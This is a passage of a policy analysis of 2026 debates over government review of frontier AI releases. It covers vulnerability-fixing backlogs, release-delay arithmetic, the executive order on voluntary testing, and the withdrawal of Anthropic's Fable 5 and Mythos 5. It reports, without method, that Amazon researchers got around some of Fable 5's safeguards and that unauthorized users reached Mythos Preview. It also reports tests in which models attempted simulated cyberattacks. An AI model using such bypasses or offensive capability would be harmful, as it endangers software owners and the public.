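The argument for controlling release begins with how long it takes to fix software. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that progress on security was now limited by checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

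Those figures came early in the 90 days that the industry usually allows before making a flaw public, so a low count was expected. The later figures are more worrying. Anthropic's public tally, which covers flaws of all severities, listed 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, or 6%, on May 22, according to the open-source security project Openwall (2026). By November 2, the tally had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 fixed, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

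At that rate the maintainers were fixing about 23 flaws a week and would need almost four years to clear the November backlog. This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports are recent, others may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainer releases a patch, even if few users have installed it. The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd and objected, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details.

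Companies can fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Open-source projects are slower mostly because they have too few people to check reports and write patches, and withholding a model does not fix that shortage.

### When a head start helps

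Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time. Whether a delay gives them enough depends on how fast they work and whether they can use the model during the delay.

Suppose a new model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's owners can fix ten a day once they have the model, so fixing them all takes 60 days. Suppose also that attackers can exploit any remaining flaw as soon as the model goes on general sale. If the developer releases it to everyone on the first day, the number of open flaws falls steadily from 600 to zero. The average is 300 over the 60 days, so the total exposure is 300 × 60, or 18,000 flaw-days.

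Now add a 30-day review window, during which the owners already have the model. They fix 300 flaws before release and the other 300 over the next 30 days. The exposure is 150 × 30, or 4,500 flaw-days. The window covers half the repair time but removes three-quarters of the exposure, because it covers the days when the most flaws are open. In general, if T is the time needed to fix everything and W is the defenders' head start, the share of the exposure that remains is:

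(1 − W/T)², for W up to T

The table applies this formula to the same 600 flaws. It compares each case with an immediate release at the same speed of repair.

| Illustrative case | Time to fix everything | Defenders' head start | Exposure remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 60 days | None | 100% |
| 30-day window, owners have the model | 60 days | 30 days | 25% |
| 30-day window, only government testers have it | 60 days | None | 100%, a month later |
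| 30-day window, but a rival sells an equal model after 10 days | 60 days | 10 days | 69% |
| 30-day window, owners fix only two flaws a day | 300 days | 30 days | 81% |

A review window that keeps the model from defenders only postpones the problem, unless the testers' findings lead the developer to improve its safeguards. If a rival releases an equal model partway through, the developer loses sales for the rest of the window and defenders gain little. If owners are slow to fix flaws, a month makes little difference. The example also leaves out new flaws. If programmers introduce ten a day and the owners fix ten a day, the backlog never shrinks, however long the window lasts.

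Users also have to install the fixes. By convention, the industry waits about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to install it. With two weeks to write the patch, a flaw can take 59 days to close, about twice as long as the window in the example. Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers can study a published patch to learn about the flaw it repairs, and that AI has made this much faster. They urged software companies to shorten the time between finding a flaw and getting the fix onto users' machines.

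It was uncertain how long the real head start would last. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months. Access restrictions can also fail sooner. On April 22, 15 days after the announcement, Security Boulevard (2026) carried a report that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos Preview. Other people may also find the same flaws without the model. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, but a criminal who found the same flaw would not have told the maintainer.

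### Who pays for misuse

A head start is a reason to delay some releases, but it does not explain why a government should choose the date. The usual argument for government control is that the victims of misuse, not the developer, bear most of the damage, which economists call an external cost. A company that ignores this cost will tend to release too early, even if it has judged its own interests correctly.

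Anthropic suggested that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, or about $42 billion a month, though it cautioned that the total is hard to estimate. Suppose that releasing a model one month early earns its developer $1 billion in extra profit and gives customers $500 million of benefit beyond what they pay. If the release raises the cost of cybercrime by 5% for that month, victims lose $2.1 billion. The developer still profits, but society is about $600 million worse off. If the cost rises by only 2%, victims lose about $830 million, and the early release is worthwhile. The break-even increase is 3.6%, but the difference between 2% and 5% is very small given how uncertain the total is. The argument shows that a developer's incentives can be wrong, but not how long a government should make it wait.

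Mythos Preview is an awkward example for this argument, because Anthropic held the model back voluntarily. A developer has some private reasons for caution, since a serious attack could damage its reputation, bring lawsuits and provoke stricter regulation. It also doesn't collect all the benefits of a release. When a company uses the model to repair its software, it protects customers who have paid the developer nothing. In principle, then, a developer could release a model too late as well as too early.

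Competition makes voluntary restraint less reliable. Anthropic expected many companies to build models as capable as Mythos Preview, and warned that one released without strong safeguards would make attacks much cheaper. A developer that withholds its model while rivals release theirs loses customers without preventing the damage. A rule that also bound its American rivals would reduce both problems.

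### Models that nobody can recall

If criminals misuse a closed model, the developer can ban their accounts, block more requests or take the model offline. The developer can't control downloaded copies of an open-weight model, as with copies of PGP, and users can try to remove any safeguards trained into them. Nobody can control the whole supply of an open-weight model after its release, so a mistaken decision to release one does much more harm than it would with a closed model.

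The British and American government testers examined this risk in July, just before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best American ones. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company attack, against 28.5 for the leaders, and never gained full control in the 41 ExploitBench cases. But it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

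By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed that exercise, although the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. The lead that Project Glasswing gave defenders was therefore shrinking by midsummer. Mythos Preview seems to have kept its advantage over open-weight models longer in building exploits than in breaking into a weakly defended network.

American rules could not have delayed Kimi K3, so strict domestic release controls are most useful if American developers are far enough ahead that foreign developers can't soon supply a substitute.

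### Biological misuse

Advocates of release controls also worry that AI could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for this risk but did not base its decision to withhold the model on the results.

More than a dozen specialists rated how much the model could help someone trying to cause a biological catastrophe. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which meant that it would save an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists praised how well it summarized research across fields, but found that it often proposed complicated plans instead of workable ones and stated guesses too confidently.

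In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for a difficult task involving a known virus. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for plans written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Nobody produced a complete plan. The trial was small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and ten using Opus 4.6, and even someone with a perfect plan would still have had to do the hard laboratory work.

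Anthropic concluded that the model could not give the help needed to create a new weapon worse than past pandemics. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that this risk would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It was less confident about known weapons and relied on automatic filters to block dangerous requests.

Biology had a larger effect on the next release. In June, Anthropic launched one new model in two forms, shortly before the government ordered both offline. Fable 5, for general use, blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went without the relevant safeguards to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5's filters were broad, and Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" wide range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model.

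Filters like these let a developer sell a model while restricting its most dangerous uses, so they cost it much less revenue than withholding the model. They also suit biology better than a short delay does. A month's head start can give a software company time to repair a flaw, but it is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. If a model made a new biological weapon much easier to build, a 30-day window would accomplish little unless officials could extend it or block the release.

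### What restriction costs defenders

Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers. They did, but they also became a standard way to make software safer. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favor defenders in the long run too, though attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release models carelessly.

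Holding a model back therefore leaves some software less secure, as the encryption limits of the 1990s did. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Software companies outside Project Glasswing could not run the same search. SecurityBrief UK reported that security practitioners were asking how businesses without access would cope as AI sped up the discovery of flaws.

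Controlled release hurts some firms more than others. A small firm that mainly uses Microsoft's or Apple's products benefits when those companies repair them, even if it never uses the model itself. A firm that writes its own software gets much less from the program, because no Glasswing partner is checking its code. Such a firm could still use a generally available model, and Carlini and colleagues thought that many could find hundreds of flaws that way. If models differ as little in finding flaws as the curl case suggests, a firm without Mythos Preview loses less than Mozilla's figures imply. But it still loses the model's ability to prove that a flaw is dangerous, which helps a small team decide what to fix first.

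Access rules can reduce this drawback if they admit enough defenders. On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocked requests, and existing Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier. The expansion made access available to more defenders, but it also gave Anthropic more applicants to vet, and each additional user increases the chance of a leak.

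## May to early June 2026: the dispute over pre-approval and the executive order

On May 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new AI models before their release. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) called the idea a stunning reversal for an administration that had championed AI development. Over the next four weeks, officials, companies and think tanks argued over whether developers should need the government's consent to release a model, and how much even a voluntary review would delay them. Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release but left them free to refuse.

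### The White House considers a review

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the change to Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model. The White House was already influencing who could use it. It opposed Anthropic's plan to raise the number of companies with access from about 50 to 120, citing security and a possible shortage of computing power for government users. Anthropic denied that there was a shortage.

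Officials first discussed a working group of technology executives and civil servants that would design a review. One option would have put the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House cyber office and the director of national intelligence in charge, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The reviewers would not necessarily have been able to block a release.

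Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further on May 6. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that he told Fox Business developers might release future models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon distanced the president from this form of pre-approval, writing that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

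### Castro's case against pre-approval

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, answered Hassett that month. He accepted that the cyber risks were real but thought requiring government permission was the wrong response.

Castro argued in part that a permission system would delay releases, create uncertainty and add compliance costs, which would discourage developers from experimenting and improving their models in small steps. Even if the review had a legal deadline, a developer that updates its model every two months would face a 30-day wait six times a year, unless the rule exempted small changes.

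Castro's main objection was that once a company needs permission, technical decisions become political and developers start competing for officials' favor. He pointed to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Under pre-approval, the government could have responded by holding up all of Anthropic's commercial releases.

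Events that spring gave this worry some support. The White House had reportedly blocked wider access to Mythos Preview, but Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that the White House had looked less closely at OpenAI's access program for GPT-5.5, a model with nearly the same cyber skills. Officials may have had a good reason to treat the two companies differently, but outsiders could not tell without published criteria. However, this happened without a pre-approval law, which was one of Sexton's reasons for wanting one.

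Castro also rejected the comparison with drugs. He argued that models are more like software or speech, and American law generally punishes harmful speech after publication instead of requiring approval beforehand. Punishment after the fact works less well for a model that can build working exploits, because the people who misuse it may be anonymous or abroad. Hassett's comparison had another weakness that Castro did not develop. A drug trial tests one product for a particular use, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and no test can show that all those uses are safe. A workable rule would have to name specific dangers and set a limit for each.

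On security, Castro thought the deeper problem was badly maintained software, which criminals already exploited without advanced AI. Better models had only made attacks cheaper. He wanted the country to repair its systems instead of suppressing the models, which implies that a long review would also keep useful tools from defenders. But his premise can also support a short delay, because if attacks become cheaper, software owners have more to fix before everyone gets the model.

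His last point was that other countries would keep building frontier models and anyone could download the open-weight ones, so American companies would carry the burden of a rule that did little to keep the technology from criminals. A few weeks' wait would use up little of a six-month lead over foreign rivals, but a review with no time limit could use up all of it.

Castro did not object to early government access itself. He wanted Congress to give CAISI more money to test models and develop safeguards with the companies. He also warned that officials might impose conditions through federal contracts, which would avoid a formal licensing system but still leave developers unsure how much influence the government had.

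### A few weeks' notice

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, had proposed a voluntary alternative on May 5 in *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). They doubted that the president could legally force a developer to hand over a model. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Biden's 2023 order had used. Officials have normally used the act's information-gathering power to inspect a company's books and find weak points in supply chains, and Ball and Frazier thought compulsory model testing did not fit that power.

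Under their plan, a developer would share a model with CAISI two or three weeks before general release, but only if the model had materially new capabilities. CAISI would test it using publicly available evaluations, but nobody could stop the release. If the tests showed a serious threat to infrastructure, CAISI would immediately warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. CISA's director could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help state governments, businesses and others find and fix their weaknesses.

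The plan would have burdened developers little, since minor updates would need no review and the wait for other releases was short. Its benefit to defenders was also limited, because two or three weeks is enough time to issue warnings but often too short to write and install a patch. The emergency money also depended on CISA's director finding that a specific significant incident was likely to happen imminently. Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a model like Mythos Preview would probably qualify, but a director could reasonably decide that a general increase in risk was not a specific incident.

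Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree to voluntary testing out of self-interest. They imagined a company that releases a model with strong hacking abilities days before an election and is then blamed for every suspected intrusion. Voluntary testing would protect the company's reputation and might also persuade officials that compulsory tests were unnecessary.

### The case for binding review

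A voluntary scheme leaves a gap if even one leading developer declines to take part, and the company with the most to lose from a bad result has the strongest reason to decline. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested two ways to put pressure on such a company. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended that developers should have to pass a government evaluation, and receive a "greenlight for release", before they could win federal contracts. It also called for mandatory reports on cyber, biological and similar risks under the Defense Production Act.

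The contract condition was the kind of indirect control that Castro had warned about. It would be legally simpler than a general ban, because the government can choose its suppliers, but it would do little to constrain a developer that did not need federal business. The reporting rule relied on the same law that Ball and Frazier considered too weak to compel testing, although requiring written reports is closer to the law's usual purpose than requiring access to the model itself.

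Support for binding rules also came from Trump's own side. More than 60 of his allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% favored government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The results suggest that a stricter order would not have lost Trump much support among his voters, although the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and people often support a safety check in principle before they hear its drawbacks.

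Some supporters of review shared Castro's fear of abuse. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz favored formal review of the largest models from the leading companies, with procedures that would be hard for officials to misuse. He expected the administration to improvise instead.

### The canceled signing

By the third week of May, the White House had drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. According to Kahn, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported voluntary vetting. Some companies, however, wanted a window of only 14 days. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) reported that industry advocates thought the order could reduce profits by slowing launches or by leading companies to change how their models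 performed to satisfy the testers. Those changes would continue to reduce profits after the review if customers liked the altered models less.

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives. He called off the ceremony with a few hours' notice, while some of them were still traveling to Washington, and told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, had phoned him that day to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would slow releases the way a license does, and that a later president could easily make it mandatory.

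The administration was also divided over who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that testing the strongest models was a reasonable idea but could greatly reduce innovation and speed (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

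Trump discussed the text again with Sacks and White House staff on June 1 and signed it privately the next day. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the May draft and the signed order, found only two notable changes: the window fell from 90 days to 30, and the agencies would now consult the Secretary of Commerce as well as the standards agency that reports to him. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed for a mandatory one.

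### What the order provides

The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. The test measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

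Sacks said that the order would apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" such as Mythos Preview, and not to routine updates, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order's text contains no such limit. If the NSA sets a fixed threshold near the level of Mythos Preview, only a few exceptional models will reach it at first, but within a year or two the order could cover almost every new frontier model. To keep the order as narrow as Sacks described, the NSA would have to keep raising the threshold.

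The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for designing the voluntary framework. They must consult the White House and the Commerce Department, but the order does not mention CAISI. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

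Many news reports described this as 30 days before public release. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, correctly described three stages: the government receives the model first, then the trusted partners, then the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage. That stage is probably the most useful for security, because it is when software owners first get the model.

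Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures address the shortage of people to repair flaws more directly than a delay does. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

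Government access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders, although the agencies still had to write those rules. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but are not required to publish the results. A developer could therefore spend a month in review and receive no result it could show to customers or investors.

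The order gives the government no power to block a launch. Section 3, which covers the framework, states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. Axios reported that Sacks and another White House official had pushed for this language, though the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson noted that the leaked May draft had also ruled out licensing. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves all existing agency powers under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

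### Does a 30-day review delay a launch?

Sacks called the shorter window a game changer because developers could take part "without delaying new model releases". That is possible if the government tests the model while the developer is still doing its own testing. Suppose the developer's tests take P days from the end of training. It gives the government a stable version on day h, the review lasts G days, and the developer needs f more days to respond to the findings. The delay is then:

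Delay = h + G + f − P, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose a developer needs 40 days for its own tests and hands over the model on day 5. A 30-day review ends on day 35, and if the testers find nothing that needs fixing, the launch goes ahead on day 40 as planned. If the review starts only after the developer has finished its own tests, the launch moves to day 70. The table applies the same assumptions to other cases. All the numbers are invented, because neither Sacks nor the order specified how long developers' own testing takes.

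| Illustrative case, with launch planned for day 40 | Government review | Launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review overlaps with the developer's tests | Days 5–35 | Day 40 | None |
| Overlap, but the findings require 10 days of fixes | Days 5–35 | Day 45 | 5 days |
| Overlap, but the developer changes the model on day 20 and the review restarts | Days 20–50 | Day 50 | 10 days |
| Overlap, but officials take 20 days to decide whether the model is covered | Days 25–55 | Day 55 | 15 days |
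| Review follows the developer's tests | Days 40–70 | Day 70 | 30 days |
| Overlap with a 90-day review | Days 5–95 | Day 95 | 55 days |

Sacks was therefore right that cutting the window from 90 days to 30 made a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, thought 90 days was longer than an entire product cycle, and no developer could fit a review that long within its own testing period. But Sacks's broader claim holds only for a developer that tests for at least five weeks and passes without trouble. A developer that normally tests for two weeks would launch 21 days late even if the review fully overlapped with its testing. If a month's delay costs $1 billion, as in the earlier illustration of a model with a six-month lead, those 21 days would cost about $700 million.

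A weakness of the order is that, as Chilson pointed out, officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for giving their views on trusted partners once the 30 days are over. A developer can reduce the risk of a late coverage decision by asking during training, but it can do little about a delay over trusted partners.

Outside testing could also delay a launch. Because the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", Mowshowitz worried that independent evaluators and security teams at other companies might have to wait until the government had finished. Suppose the developer in the example had planned outside testing for days 20 to 40. If testing could not start until day 35, it would end on day 55, and the launch would be 15 days late even though the government had kept to its schedule.

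The partner stage could delay a launch more than the review. If the developer would otherwise have gone straight to general release, and partners have the model for 30 days from day 35, the public launch moves from day 40 to day 65. For a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already limited to selected partners, this stage might add no delay.

A short review that never delays a launch may achieve less. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued that 30 days gave testers and developers little time to agree on how serious a flaw was and how to fix it, and that rolling out the fixes would take additional time. In the example, the developer has only five days between the end of the review and the launch. Even if a review doesn't change the model, the government can use what it learns to protect its own networks. But if the testers find a serious problem late, the developer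 has to either delay the launch or release the model with the problem unsolved.

### Reactions to the order

The leading developers welcomed the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "gets the balance right" (Malik, 2026). George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said the company would let officials assess its models before release (Engadget, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Anthropic and Microsoft each called the order an important step. Google's Kent Walker said it would help give defenders the tools they needed (CGTN, 2026).

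This support suggests that the companies did not expect a 30-day voluntary window to seriously damage their business. It is weak evidence of the actual harm, though, because they had other reasons to express support. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares and had reason to avoid a quarrel with the White House. Companies that wanted federal contracts also had good reason to participate, and Mowshowitz expected every leading developer to do so. He considered the order a licensing requirement in practice, since few companies would risk refusing the president, but he still preferred it to no policy.

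Ball thought the order was a small-to-medium mistake, although he had proposed a review of similar length a month earlier. He objected mainly to the secrecy. Most AI company employees lack security clearances, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. He also asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Frazier, writing later in Lawfare with another co-author, was more positive and compared the order's "conspicuously hands-off" review to the earlier proposal.

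Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed the order but wanted a civilian agency to run the tests. He warned that sending models through a spy agency could reduce trust in them and demand for them in Europe and elsewhere. If he is right, a developer could lose foreign sales even when the review causes no delay. He suggested that the NSA keep its test questions secret but let anyone submit a model and receive a score.

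Others thought the order was too weak. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, called it underwhelming. An article in Just Security argued that a government test able to detect dangerous cyber skills would be a sound basis for mandatory review, but that the administration had undermined it by leaving participation voluntary. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, saw the prospect of mandatory review as a danger to the industry. He thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because Trump had signed practically the same document.

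OpenAI asked for a stricter rule than the one its chief executive had praised. On the day of the signing it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law that would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models, though CAISI could not block their release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. The blueprint also addressed two of the delays in the example above by having Congress define when an updated model needed a new evaluation and by letting developers use outside testers "before or alongside" the government's review.

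## June 2026: two Anthropic models withdrawn by government order

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump invited developers to submit their models for voluntary review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. The episode is the first direct evidence of how such an order harms a developer.

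### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched the two models on Tuesday, June 9, and described Fable 5 as more capable than anything it had made generally available. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported an account from Anthropic's side that the company had told officials the launch date several times and that they had not objected. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

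Researchers at Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about another subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the finding the same day, but added that he was worried about the cyber skills of every frontier model, including other companies' models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

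Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1pm, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm. By about 10pm users had lost access, less than four days after the launch. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

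### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not order Anthropic to shut the models down. He acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It lets the Commerce Department privately inform a single company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that the department has regularly sent these "is informed" letters to chip companies about specific Chinese buyers. It had never sent one that covered the citizens of every foreign country.

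American export law can also treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Lutnick's letter therefore applied, for example, to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, even one who worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic could not limit service to Americans because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder because they build models into internal tools and automated systems, which foreign employees may use without logging in to Anthropic, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Because the order took effect at once, a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply. With several weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built identity checks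 and kept many of its American sales.

Many lawyers doubted that the law authorized the order. Lutnick relied on the department's previously unused power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knew of no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to require a license for every foreigner.

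It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power.

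The department's best response may be to point to distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. If a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, access to the model would transfer some of the technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compared this with software in object code, the form that computers run. Skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule exempts object code. It would be odd to exempt object code but control a chatbot's answers because they might be used to copy the model's abilities.

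On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. House members had already told Lutnick in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), that his use of export law raised important questions for the wider AI industry. In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The doubtful legal basis gave developers little immediate protection, because a company facing criminal penalties has to comply before it can contest the order, and it loses sales in the meantime.

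### Why the government acted

David Sacks, who still advised the White House, gave the administration's version over the weekend, Fortune (2026) reported. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the problem and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it worked on the problem.

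The administration had reason to take the warning seriously. Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic's success, and Anthropic had kept a similar model from the public in April because of its hacking capabilities. If Amazon had exposed those capabilities, attackers could have used them from anywhere while the two sides argued. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not yet reach that level. Any model that did would have to go through the administration first, so the government could prepare its own defenses.

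Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use, and more recently the two sides had argued over who had access to Mythos Preview. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, wrote that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports identified as the firm, denied any links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

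This history helps explain why the order restricted access by nationality. Such a rule is a poor remedy for the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which a criminal in the United States could exploit as easily as one abroad. The weakness also mattered little for Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards. A nationality rule covering both models makes more sense if officials were also worried about foreign access to Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentioned reports of concern about a China-linked group, but those reports relied on anonymous sources.

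### Anthropic's reply and the security experts' letter

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the finding narrow and the flaws minor, and argued that other public models could find them too. No tester had discovered a method that broadly defeated Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model impossible to trick. It argued that recalling every model with a weakness of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic still wanted Congress to let officials block unsafe models, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

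Anthropic's later tests supported the claim that the finding was narrow. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that the most serious result in Amazon's report had been matched by all eight other models it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, but some outsiders reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

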